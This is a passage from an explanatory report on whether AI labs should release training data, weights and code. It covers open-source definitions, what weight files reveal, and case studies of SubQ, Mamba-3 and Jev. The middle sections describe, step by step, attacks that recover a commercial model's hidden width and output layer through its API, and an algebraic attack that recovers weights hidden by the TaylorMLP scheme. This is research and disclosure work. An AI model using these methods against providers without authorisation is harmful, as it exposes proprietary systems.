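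The results varied a lot between runs. In the best one, the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80.0%, far above the average. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues found two checkpoints with the same score on arithmetic, 3.5%. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%.

Outsiders could not have made these comparisons with only the final weights. Because the extra 5 billion tokens came from a published mixture, outsiders could next remove the mathematics from it, repeat that short stretch of training and see whether random rewards still work.

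### Whether "open source" should require the data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A system qualifies if its weights and the code for training and running it are available on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. The definition requires only a description of the training data, covering what it is, where it came from, how the developers selected and processed it, and where others can get the parts that are obtainable. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

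OSI argues mainly that developers are often not allowed to share their training data. A hospital can lawfully train a model on patient records that it could never publish, and what copyright law allows varies by country. If the definition required the data, open-source AI would be limited to subjects where all the text is free to copy. OSI's supporters add that people who adapt a model usually start from its weights rather than retrain it from scratch.

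Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, reply that open source has always meant access to everything used to build the software, which for a model includes the data. The Free Software Foundation takes a similar position, although it accepts that a developer may have good reasons to keep medical data private. It says such a model may be ethical to use but shouldn't be called free. Meta, whose Llama models don't meet even OSI's standard, objected that the standard is too strict.

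The two sides want the label for different purposes. A company that wants to adapt a model and sell the result needs permission and working code, and OSI's definition requires both. Someone who wants to know whether MATH-500 was in the training data needs the text itself. They can find it from a description if every source is still online. If the description mentions only web pages and a filter for test problems, they can't check the text, which is the same problem the Qwen researchers had.

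In 2026 the definition still didn't require the data, but some developers follow stricter rules. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, uses a definition from the LLM360 project that includes the data and the checkpoints.

### Reasons for withholding data

Copyright is a serious obstacle to publishing training data. Even where the law allows a company to train on a book, it may well forbid posting the book for download. A full list of sources would also help authors who want to sue. The company therefore has good reason to withhold its data and sources, but that doesn't justify taking its claims about them on trust.

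Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold some data than other data. Web text contains names, addresses and things people have since deleted, and a developer can't recall a dataset once thousands of people have copied it. Publishing a list of web addresses instead avoids some of this harm, because later users can't download pages that their owners have taken down. But as pages disappear, the dataset slowly becomes impossible to rebuild.

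Competition is probably the most common reason for withholding training details. Michaelov and colleagues link the growing scarcity of information about commercial models to developers' wish to preserve their advantages. Unlike privacy, competition is a reason to withhold everything, including harmless data and the programs that select it. It also makes a lab's claims about its methods harder to believe. If a lab says its data is valuable enough to keep secret, that data may have produced the gain the lab credits to its new algorithm.

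Most of the checks described here didn't involve retraining a large model. Almost nobody can afford to do that, which is the usual objection to publishing data. An ordinary computer can search a dataset for 500 problems, though it may take some time. A university group can run reinforcement learning on a small model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists one outside project, DeepScaleR, that took 3,800 GPU-hours and about $4,500.

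The objection applies more strongly to the assumption that the published data is the data the lab used. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, points out that this is very difficult to verify because repeating the whole run costs so much. A dishonest developer could post a clean dataset and train on another that included the test questions. The *Gaperon* team openly trained on test questions as an experiment, mixing them into the last 100 billion tokens of one model's training. Re-running the training between two saved checkpoints on the published data could expose a swapped dataset, but only if the swap happened in a stretch that the tester can afford to repeat.

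## What runnable weights reveal about a model's design

A weight file shows much of a model's design, though it doesn't record how the lab trained it. Outsiders need the weights and inference code to re-run a benchmark score reliably, and anyone who has both can also work out the architecture. A lab whose advantage is a new kind of attention layer therefore can't let others check its scores this way without revealing the layer. This is less of a problem for labs whose advantage lies in their training data, because they can release a model and keep the data private, as DeepSeek did with R1.

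### What a weight file contains

Many open-weight models come in safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face designed. The file starts with a header that gives the name, number type and dimensions of every array (a grid of numbers), and the numbers follow. The names usually show which layer an array belongs to and what it is for. Because the header gives the dimensions, a reader can learn the sizes without loading the numbers. An example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to read a model's vocabulary size and width from the dimensions of a single array. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.

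The weights file contains no program, so the rules for combining its arrays have to come from the inference code and a short configuration file. PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a page from the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, presents the lack of a program as a safety feature, because loading the file can't run harmful code.

Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, is a good example because its design is simple. Its vocabulary array has 128,256 rows, one for each token, and 4,096 columns. The number of columns is the model's width. A second array of the same size, at the end of the model, turns the last list of 4,096 numbers into a score for every token. Most of the other arrays belong to 32 numbered layers.

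Each layer first applies attention, which computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each query with the keys of earlier tokens and gives more weight to the values of tokens whose keys match better. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, expanding its 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and then reducing them back to 4,096. Small normalisation arrays keep the numbers in a workable range.

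| Arrays | Dimensions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and attention output | 2 arrays of 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 |
| Keys and values | 2 arrays of 1,024 × 4,096 | 8,388,608 |
| Feed-forward | 3 arrays of 14,336 × 4,096 | 176,160,768 |
| Normalisation | 2 arrays of 4,096 | 8,192 |
| **One layer** | | **218,112,000** |
| 32 layers | | 6,979,584,000 |
| Input and output vocabulary | 2 arrays of 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 |
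| Final normalisation | 1 array of 4,096 | 4,096 |
| **Whole model** | | **8,030,261,248** |

The total of about 8.03 billion weights explains the "8B" in the name. At two bytes per weight, the files take up about 16 gigabytes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, gives the same width, number of layers and feed-forward size, so the arithmetic only confirms what Meta had published, but it would work just as well if Meta had published only the files.

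### What the sizes leave open

An attention layer splits each query into equal pieces called heads and compares each piece separately. The 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3 8B query could be 32 heads of 128 or 64 heads of 64, and the weight arrays would be the same size either way. According to a table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), Meta used heads of 128 in Llama 3.1 8B and heads of 64 in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3 8B's configuration file specifies the split, and a copy on Hugging Face lists 32 heads for queries and 8 for keys and values.

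The weight arrays may also contain no record of which earlier tokens a layer can attend to. Mistral 7B, a French model from 2023, uses sliding-window attention, according to *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026). Each token attends only to a limited stretch of text before it. Removing the window would change the model's answers to long prompts without adding or removing any weights. The same is true of changing the pattern of short and long windows in Karpathy's nanochat.

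Word order is another example. Llama 3 rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position in the text. The rotation has no learned weights, and one number in the configuration file, 500,000, sets how fast the angle changes. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who diagrams open-weight models and rebuilds some of them from scratch, reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, leaves this step out entirely.

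A model may use an array in an unfamiliar way even if the array's name and size are familiar. In slides from an April talk, Raschka (2026) shows that the standard normalisation step multiplies by the stored number, while the one in Google's Gemma models multiplies by one plus that number. If the stored number is 0.1, the two results differ by a factor of eleven.

Code can also use the same arrays more than once. The small model Nanbeige 4.2 3B runs its stack of 22 layers twice, as Raschka explains in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. Someone who only counted the arrays would conclude that the model has 22 layers and underestimate their computation by half.

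A lab could publish the weights and keep the code to itself. For a familiar design, this would hide very little. An outsider could write one version with 32 attention heads and another with 64, run both on ordinary text, and keep the one that predicts the next token well. If the lab has invented a new attention rule, outsiders have no short list of options to try, and the rule might stay secret much longer. But until someone works it out, nobody outside the lab can run the model properly, so the weights don't help anyone check its score. Publishing working code as well would let outsiders check the score, but the code, much more than the weights, would reveal the rule.

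Some new rules leave traces in the weights. In November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which replaced the attention mechanism in 24 of the model's 93 layers. The new version includes a learned component that selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. Because the component is learned, it has its own arrays, which an outsider would notice. The limit of 2,048 is set in the configuration file.

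### How quickly outsiders document a design

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Raschka published a diagram of its architecture the next day, with notes on what was new. SGLang, an outside project that makes software for running models, announced support from the day of release in its post *Kimi K3*, which also described the layers in detail. SGLang probably needed some help from Moonshot beforehand to support the model that early.

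This was not unusual. Raschka had documented six other releases from the week or so before K3. By early December, *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* counted 93 models in his online collection, most with a public configuration file attached.

Besides the weights and code, Raschka had Moonshot's technical report, and K3 is largely a scaled-up version of a model Moonshot had released the year before. These examples show how fast an expert can work with a lab's cooperation. A lab that released working code without an explanation would slow people down, though probably not by much, since Raschka's usual method relies on the code. In an April article, he says that papers have become less detailed, so he starts from the configuration file and a working implementation, because "'working' code doesn't lie". He adds that the method doesn't really apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

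To check his understanding, he writes his own version of the model and compares it with the reference implementation in two stages. First he fills small copies of both with the same random weights and compares them layer by layer until they match. Then he loads the trained weights and checks that both programs generate the same text. The first stage doesn't need the trained weights, so a lab that published only its inference code would still reveal the architecture.

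### What stays hidden

Publishing everything needed to run a model still leaves its training data and most of its training settings hidden, including some settings that look like part of the design. For example, Llama 3's developers packed several documents into each training sequence and blocked attention between them. The block applied only during training, so a user would not find it in the weights or need it in the inference code, and outsiders know about it because Meta described it.

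Runnable weights also don't reveal failed attempts or the reasons for design choices. Anyone can see that Nanbeige runs its layers twice, but not whether the developers tried three passes. Their report says that further passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower and more expensive. Moonshot reports that a new kind of connection between K3's layers consistently improves the model a little and adds about 4% to the cost of training. An outsider can copy the connection from the code, but must rely on Moonshot's claims about these effects.

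How much a lab loses by revealing its design depends on where its advantage comes from. Meta said that Llama 3's architecture did not differ significantly from its predecessors', and credited the gains mainly to better data and larger-scale training. If that is right, knowing about the 32 layers and the width of 4,096 would help a competitor little. If a lab's gains came from a new architecture, releasing runnable weights would reveal more of its advantage.

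### How a service leaks its model's width

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't hide all of its design. Just before a model picks a token, it multiplies a list of numbers by its output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width. Llama 3 8B computes 128,256 scores from only 4,096 numbers, so the scores can't vary independently.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens might calculate two numbers, *x* and *y*, from the prompt and give the tokens scores of *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*. Three prompts might produce the scores (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4). An outsider who never sees the output array can notice that the third score is always the sum of the first two. Only two of the three scores are independent, so the width must be 2.

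For a real model, the outsider collects score lists from thousands of prompts. Once the number of lists reaches the model's width, every further list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The lists therefore lie in a space whose dimension equals the model's width, and a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds that dimension.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on commercial models. OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers used the bonus to push four tokens at a time into the top five, read off their probabilities and subtracted the bonus. They could repeat this across the vocabulary to reconstruct a complete list of scores, apart from a constant that doesn't matter.

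With OpenAI's permission, the researchers measured the widths of five of its models. Three older models had widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536, and each width cost a dollar or two to find. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole output array of two of the older models, up to a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the scores.

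Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found nearly the same method independently and did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. They measured it at between 4,600 and 4,650. They reasonably guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the result too high.

A model's size depends on more than its width. A model of width 4,096 with the proportions of Llama 3 8B would have about 8 billion weights with 32 layers and about 15 billion with 64. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion weights per token, because most known models of that width do. They also warned that its total could be much higher if only some weights were active at a time.

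### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial providers now return at most the probability of the token the model picked, and no longer let users adjust the scores.

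These restrictions also made it harder to check the services. Finlayson and colleagues had pointed out that the space of possible scores works as a signature for a model. If the scores change but the space stays the same, the company may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the company has probably retrained the whole model. Outsiders could have used this to detect the unannounced updates that make closed models hard to study. Finlayson and colleagues recommended that companies leave the leak open for this reason, and because knowing the width does not let a competitor copy the model.

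A company can also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random numbers and extra columns at the last step. An outsider who measures the width through a service therefore has to trust that the company hasn't disguised it, while someone with a downloaded file can check the size of an array directly.

Some information still leaks under the new rules. Ellis and colleagues sent models mixtures of scripts, emoji and symbols, which spread the probability over many possible next tokens. They repeated each prompt up to a million times, kept the tokens that appeared under many different prompts, and used those tokens' probabilities to estimate each model's width. To estimate the number of layers, they timed how long each model took to start answering prompts of different lengths, since each layer adds to the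 delay.

They tested this on 32 open-weight models whose designs they knew. The estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, even when the width was already known. With errors that large, someone could still tell a model of 7 billion weights from one of 70 billion, but not from one of 10 billion.

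The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, this rough estimate would cost $400,000. The method's timing measurements would also be less reliable on a commercial service, where the hardware is unknown and other users affect the delay.

A cheaper approach uses only the text a model produces. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimated minimum sizes for 21 closed models from how well they had memorised popular texts. The highest minimum for an OpenAI model was 217 billion weights, for GPT-5.3 Chat. For Claude Sonnet 4, one version of the method gave 281 billion and another gave 405 billion. The gap between those two figures roughly indicates how uncertain the estimates are.

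None of these methods recovers the rules inside the model, and that may be impossible from its outputs alone. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built toy models that differed below the last layer but gave the same outputs, apart from rounding. In one example, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an inner array could change without affecting any output. In another, Khilar added two units whose effects cancelled, which changed only the size of an inner layer. Real models are far more complicated, and Khilar leaves a general proof open. Still, offering a model only as a service probably reveals a few sizes at most, whereas releasing runnable weights reveals the whole design.

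### Releases that hide part of the model

Several kinds of release try to let outsiders run a model on their own premises without seeing everything in it:

| Release | What it hides | What an outsider can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | The readable code, until someone reverse-engineers it | The score, and the running cost on supported hardware |
| Encrypted weights, unlocked to run | The weights on disk, but not in memory | The same as for a compiled program |
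| Computation on encrypted weights | The weights | The score on a short test, but not the normal running cost |
| Locked hardware | The weights and code, while the lock holds | The score, speed and power use of that device |
| Transformed weights | The values of some weights, but not the design | The score, but not the normal speed |

A compiled program consists of processor instructions that people find very hard to read. It gives testers a copy that the lab can't change. They can run it on a machine with no internet connection, which rules out the possibility that it passes prompts to another company's model, as users suspected Reflection 70B of doing. But the credit assignment problem returns, because the program could contain a calculator or a list of stored answers.

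An engineer who can run a model can reconstruct much of its design with standard tools for measuring performance. These tools record the operations a graphics processor carries out and how long they take. Encrypting the weight file adds little protection, because the program has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and the owner of the machine can then copy them from memory.

Cryptographers have a stronger approach, in which computers calculate a model's answer without decrypting the weights. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that this takes orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary inference. The developers of PUMA, one such system, said in 2023 that it could run a Llama model with 7 billion weights in five minutes. These methods usually assume that both sides know the architecture, so they protect the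 weights but not the design of a new attention layer. The lab generally has to take part in the calculation or decrypt the result, so it can end the checks at any time.

With locked hardware, the lab builds the model into circuits that work only in a particular configuration, and could lend the device to a tester. (Secure chips can also certify a result that the lab produced itself.) The tester can measure the device's score and power use, but can't tell how the model would perform on other hardware. The tester also can't examine the model's internals, so the device is no use for safety research like that of the Singapore team, who located and edited the layers responsible for refusals.

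A lab can also give users transformed weights that produce nearly the same answers. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) proposed TaylorMLP, which does this for a model's feed-forward layers. These layers pass numbers through a curved function, which a polynomial can closely approximate near any chosen point. The lab releases the polynomial's coefficients instead of the original weights. Users can still run the model, but up to about eight times more slowly. Wang and colleagues consider the delay an advantage because it discourages large-scale unauthorised use.

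Yang and colleagues broke the method with algebra. Each coefficient is a hidden weight multiplied by a factor that depends on one other unknown, and the release contains several coefficients for each weight. For example, suppose the hidden weight is 3 and the unknown is 2, and the lab publishes the weight times the unknown (6) and the weight times the square of the unknown (12). Dividing 12 by 6 gives the unknown, 2, and dividing 6 by 2 then gives the weight, 3. The real equations are harder, but a computer can solve them in the same way.

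In six models with up to 13 billion weights, the attack recovered at least 99.76% of the disguised weights to within 1%. It took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor and cost no more than $0.22. Wang and colleagues had found that users couldn't reconstruct the weights with the help of other datasets, but their test didn't cover an attacker who solved the equations.

Even if TaylorMLP were never broken, it would not hide a model's architecture, because users need the inference code to run the model, which reveals the design. It would suit a lab that doesn't mind revealing the design but wants to control who can run the model at full speed.

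Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a method define exactly what it should prevent, prove that it prevents this under stated assumptions, and invite attacks before a lab relies on it. They also warn that a developer can't easily switch to another method after releasing a model. If a lab had published a valuable model in TaylorMLP's format in 2024, it could not have taken back the copies when the attack appeared in June 2025.

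## The arguments for publishing results and withholding weights

A lab may publish only its results if it can't let outsiders run its model without revealing the design and can't reliably disguise the weights. The reason labs usually give is either that competitors would copy the design or that malicious people could use the model to do harm.

### The competition argument

Suppose a start-up's main asset is a new attention layer. The argument for keeping its weights private has four premises:

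- Weights that outsiders can run reveal the layer.
- Richer companies could then copy it quickly.
- The start-up would lose more from the copying than it would gain in trust.
- Other evidence can persuade the people it needs to persuade.

The premise about weights is solid, because running a model requires code that implements its design. The strength of the other premises varies from case to case. Subquadratic, a Miami start-up, is a useful test of them because it released its evidence in stages between May and December 2026.

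### SubQ in May: figures without a model

In ordinary, or dense, attention, a model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Sparse attention saves work by comparing only some pairs. The hard part is choosing the right pairs without first comparing them all. On 5 May Subquadratic announced SubQ, a model that it said chooses pairs by their content and does work that grows only in proportion to the text's length. Its co-founder Alex Whedon said this choice is "kind of where the secret sauce is," according to The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*.

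Subquadratic made large claims for SubQ but published neither weights nor a technical report. *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the launch, lists a claimed 52-fold speed-up over a standard attention program at 1 million tokens, about 1,000 times less computation at 12 million tokens, and a score of 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test. Subquadratic also said that one long-text test cost $8 to run on SubQ and about $2,600 on Anthropic's top model.

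Outsiders could check little beyond how the figures were presented. Within hours, readers on the forum Hacker News noticed that a chart made the gap between 81% and 87% look smaller than it was. The engineer Dan McAteer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos", after the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected that SubQ was either Kimi or DeepSeek, both Chinese open-weight models, with sparse attention added by further training. When asked, Whedon acknowledged that the team had started from open-source weights, but this did not confirm whether Depue had guessed the right model.

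Starting from someone else's weights is common, but much of the credit for a high programming score then belongs to the original developers, because a model that wrote good code before Subquadratic replaced its attention will probably still write good code afterwards. To judge what Subquadratic's changes contributed, an outsider would need to compare the altered model with the original, which is impossible without knowing which model Subquadratic started from. Anyone with SubQ's weights could have compared the dimensions of its arrays with Kimi's and DeepSeek's in a few minutes.

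### The June report and Appen's test

On 16 June Subquadratic published a technical report on a new version of its SubQ model. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), the accompanying announcement, describes how the team replaced the dense attention in "an existing open-weight frontier model", which it does not name. They lengthened the training texts in four stages, from 262,000 tokens to 2 million, and then trained the model on about a trillion tokens of books, long documents and code.

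Readers now had more figures to compare. Subquadratic said that its attention needed 64.5 times less computation than dense attention at 1 million tokens. If the computation for dense attention grows with the square of the length and SubQ's grows in proportion to the length, the saving should also grow in proportion, reaching about 770 times at 12 million tokens. The company also said that the model uses 0.13% of the possible pairs at that length, which implies the same saving. The "nearly 1,000x" in the announcement's summary is higher than these figures support, but the two underlying numbers agree. That makes a careless mistake less likely, though a company could also publish consistent figures that were wrong.

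The announced speed-up of 56 times was only for a single attention layer. If attention took 90% of the original model's running time, the whole model would run about 8.6 times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before.

Subquadratic also hired Appen, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reports that Appen hid one fact in a very long text and asked the model to find it, 50 times at each length. The model succeeded every time at 1 million and 2 million tokens. At 6 million and 12 million, Appen instead tested a smaller "nano" variant, which scored 98%. Subquadratic's own table lists all four results under SubQ 1.1 Small.

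Fifty trials are too few to measure the success rate precisely. With 49 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 99.9%, so the model might fail one time in nine or almost never. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of 93%. The task was also an easy version of its kind, because the hidden fact sits among a few repeated filler sentences and stands out much more than a clause in a real contract. An ordinary search program could pass such a test without any new attention layer, and a tester who can reach the model only through a service can't rule out that such a program is helping it.

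Appen's programming test was much larger, with 1,055 problems and four attempts at each. The model solved 89.7% of the problems at least once, with a margin of error of about 2 points. This is good evidence that replacing the model's attention mechanism didn't ruin its programming. But the problems are short, so the score is little evidence of how the model handles long texts.

Neither result concerns speed, which was the main claim. The Next Web presented the 56-fold speed-up as one of Appen's findings, but the summary by Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani lists tests of retrieval, programming, business tasks and graduate-level reasoning, but no tests of speed. The confusion may come from Subquadratic's announcement, where the statement that Appen had verified "the benchmark results above" directly follows a section on efficiency. In June, Depue concluded that the company might have built something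 useful but had not yet shown that it had solved the bottleneck.

### The public service in December

On 2 December Subquadratic opened a service to the public with a new model, Savant, which accepts up to 4 million tokens. The largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic accept 1 million, according to *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026). Whedon, now chief executive, said he had started with 4 million instead of the 12 million advertised in May so that customers could get used to that length first. Customers therefore can't use Savant to test the claims about 12 million tokens.

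Any customer can test how the model's speed changes with the length of the prompt. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that Savant starts to answer after 10.28 seconds when it receives 1 million tokens and after 45 seconds when it receives 4 million. Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas the attention work in a dense model would grow 16-fold. Customers would soon notice if the delay grew with the square of the length, although the company could be using more hardware for longer prompts, and another sparse method might give a similar curve.

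Savant's scores are testable too, though testing them takes many tokens. Subquadratic reports 92.6% on RULER, a set of 13 retrieval and aggregation tasks, with 4-million-token prompts. Repeating the test with 50 prompts per task would take 2.6 billion tokens.

No one can find out from the service where the performance comes from. Subquadratic says it can train models with its sparse attention throughout, instead of adding it to a finished dense model as it did with SubQ 1.1 Small, but a customer can't tell how it made Savant. A bank that wants to search its contracts may not care, but a researcher who wants to know whether this attention layer beats other sparse ones can't run the comparison. Investors and potential buyers of the company can ask to see the design under a confidentiality agreement. So the premise that other evidence can persuade people holds quite well for those who pay Subquadratic,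 but poorly for researchers who might want to build on its work.

### Mamba-3, released with its code

Mamba-3 came out seven weeks before SubQ and deals with the same problem. It keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token instead of looking back at earlier tokens, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Its developers, including Albert Gu and Tri Dao, posted their paper on 16 March and made the model and code public from the first day.

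Mamba-3's developers claimed much less than Subquadratic. According to *The Verification Gap*, a version of Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion weights was 1.8 points more accurate than a competing design called Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-3 predicted as well as its predecessor with a summary half the size. The developers wrote that models of this type are naturally worse at retrieving details, and predicted that future models would mostly combine such layers with ordinary attention.

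According to the essay, a researcher with a GPU could confirm or contradict in a weekend any specific claim in the paper. That estimate is fair for the claims about speed and about the released models' scores. The comparison with Gated DeltaNet is harder to check. A tester has everything needed to do it, but has to train both designs from scratch, which would probably take weeks on one GPU.

Mamba-3 is weak evidence against the competition argument, because its developers had less to lose from openness. Academic researchers earn credit by publishing, and Together AI, which published the launch post, makes money from running open models. Mamba-3 also went largely unnoticed outside technical circles, while SubQ's 1,000-fold figure spread within hours. A start-up looking for investors and customers could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to publish its weights to get attention.

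### How quickly rivals matched Jev

Another product from 2026 is better evidence on whether rivals copy quickly. In mid-September the start-up TypeSafe launched Jev, a "decision model". A customer's software sends Jev a text and some questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as which of three departments should handle a complaint, and Jev returns only a probability for each answer. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reported on 20 September that TypeSafe had published no weights and no model card, the usual summary of a model's design and tests.

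Rivals appeared within weeks:

| Date (2026) | Rival product | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Cloudflare's Clef and Clef-flash | Yes |
| By 6 October | OpenAI's Decisions API, announced on 29 September | No |
| By 13 October | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Not stated in the reports |
| By 13 October | Perplexity's Decider | Yes |

Willison's *Release* (2026) found that OpenAI's interface was very similar to Jev's, with the same three question types (yes or no, a choice from a list, and a rating). Smith's *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (2026) describes Microsoft's product as a direct competitor. Sina's *Jev引爆决策AI模型新赛道，爆红后被卷入原创争议* (2026), which relays a report by Tom's Hardware, also names Fastino's model Glide.

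Outsiders also tried to work out the design. Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, sent Jev about 10,000 requests, measured how the delay changed with the length of the text, and tested what happened when he changed the order of the questions. If fifty questions about a long report take hardly longer than one, the model has probably read the report only once. Hume concluded that Jev is probably a language model that reads the text once, handles each question separately and stops before it would normally start writing. He published this on 17 September, within days of the launch, and called it speculative. He was least sure whether Jev uses only part of its weights for each token.

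Cloudflare's design is public, and it resembles Hume's guess. According to a Register report in Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026), Clef runs one of Alibaba's Qwen models once over the input and then scores the possible answers in parallel. Cloudflare measured Clef on TypeSafe's own tests and said it beat Jev in three of the four areas. Nobody had reproduced Cloudflare's scores on a separate public ranking by 1 October.

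Rivals offered the same kind of product as Jev, but they may not have copied its design. They could build their products without it because they had language models of their own or could download one. OpenAI may have begun its version before Jev came out, and nobody outside TypeSafe could say how closely Clef matches Jev because the design was still secret. That secrecy may have protected some details, but it didn't give TypeSafe a long period without competition.

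Nandakishor Mukkunnoth, founder of ConvAI Innovations, says the idea was public long before. In March 2025 Mukkunnoth published a paper on SalesRLAgent, a model that estimates probabilities for sales conversations, and released its weights and data. Mukkunnoth says it attracted less notice because it served only one kind of business. If SalesRLAgent and Jev are as similar as Mukkunnoth says, other companies ignored an open design for almost eighteen months, then matched a closed product within weeks of its success. That suggests copying depends more on proof of demand than on access to weights. Tom's Hardware reported the claim as an accusation that TypeSafe had copied the research, but outsiders can't settle this while Jev's design is secret.

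### Why some designs take longer to copy

Withholding weights slows competitors because they have to pay for a large training run of their own, even when they know the model's design. OpenAI described the design of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld the weights, and Meta did not release a model of the same size, OPT-175B, until 2022.

SubQ is closer to Jev in this respect, since a rival could also start from an open-weight model. If that model uses 30 billion weights per token, training it on another trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight and token. A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second would need 125,000 hours, which costs $250,000 at $2 an hour. Attention over very long texts would add to the bill, but a large company could easily pay it. Subquadratic ran more than a hundred experiments on six or seven generations of the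 model to find its method. A rival with the design could skip most of those experiments.

On the other hand, large labs have good reason to distrust a new design. Some improvements that work in small models fail in larger ones, as Karpathy found with nanochat, so a lab would test the layer at several sizes, perhaps for months, before putting it into a model that millions of people use. But a start-up also needs months to find customers and rent enough hardware to serve them, so the rival's delay may be too short to protect it.

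Seven months after SubQ's launch, the leading labs' models still accepted no more than 1 million tokens, according to Dotson. Secrecy may have helped Subquadratic here, but the labs may also have seen little demand for longer texts. Whedon says the businesses his company has worked with typically use only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept 1 million.

### What secrecy costs, and two alternatives

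Despite doubts about SubQ, tens of thousands of people had joined its waiting list by June, according to The Next Web. Secrecy probably hurts recruiting more than it hurts customer demand. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and one who joins a secretive start-up may have nothing to show a later employer. A famous lab can make up for this with money and computers, but an unknown one asks applicants to trust a method they haven't seen.

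Some companies evidently think publishing is worth the loss. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, including its new kind of connection between layers, and those of K3.1 Pro less than four months later. Its example doesn't settle what Subquadratic should do, because a company with several strong models can more easily give away one design than a company with a single idea.

A patent would let the company publish its design and keep the exclusive right to use it, but the company has to apply before it releases anything, because in many countries earlier publication rules out a patent. Infringement is also difficult to notice if the rival's model is closed too, and a small change to the rule for choosing pairs might avoid the patent's wording. Google's competitors build transformers even though Google holds a US patent on the transformer.

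Releasing the weights late is more promising. A secret loses value as rivals catch up and as the company replaces its own models, so a lab can publish when the advantage has mostly gone. Google DeepMind released the code of its protein model AlphaFold 3 six months after the paper. Subquadratic says that Savant uses a new, more efficient version of its attention method, so the company could now release SubQ 1.1 Small and keep the improvements secret. This would still reveal the basic way of choosing pairs, and if most of the value lies there, Subquadratic would have to wait longer. For most research purposes, though, being able to check a claim after a year is much better than never being able to check it.

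### Papers that leave out the code

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) argue in *Position* that a company that keeps its software private to slow down competitors gains only a little time if its paper contains enough information for others to rebuild the method. If it doesn't, nobody can reproduce the work and the paper has little scientific value.

The two cases are less distinct than this suggests, because a paper can make rebuilding possible but slow. Hicsonmez and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by the researcher Edward Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, where success meant reproducing at least three-quarters of a paper's claims. When the original researchers helped, the rate was 85%. Those who helped may also have written clearer papers, but the gap suggests that a paper can contain most of a method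 and still lack details that its developers know. A company that publishes such a paper may gain more than a little time, and its readers still learn something.

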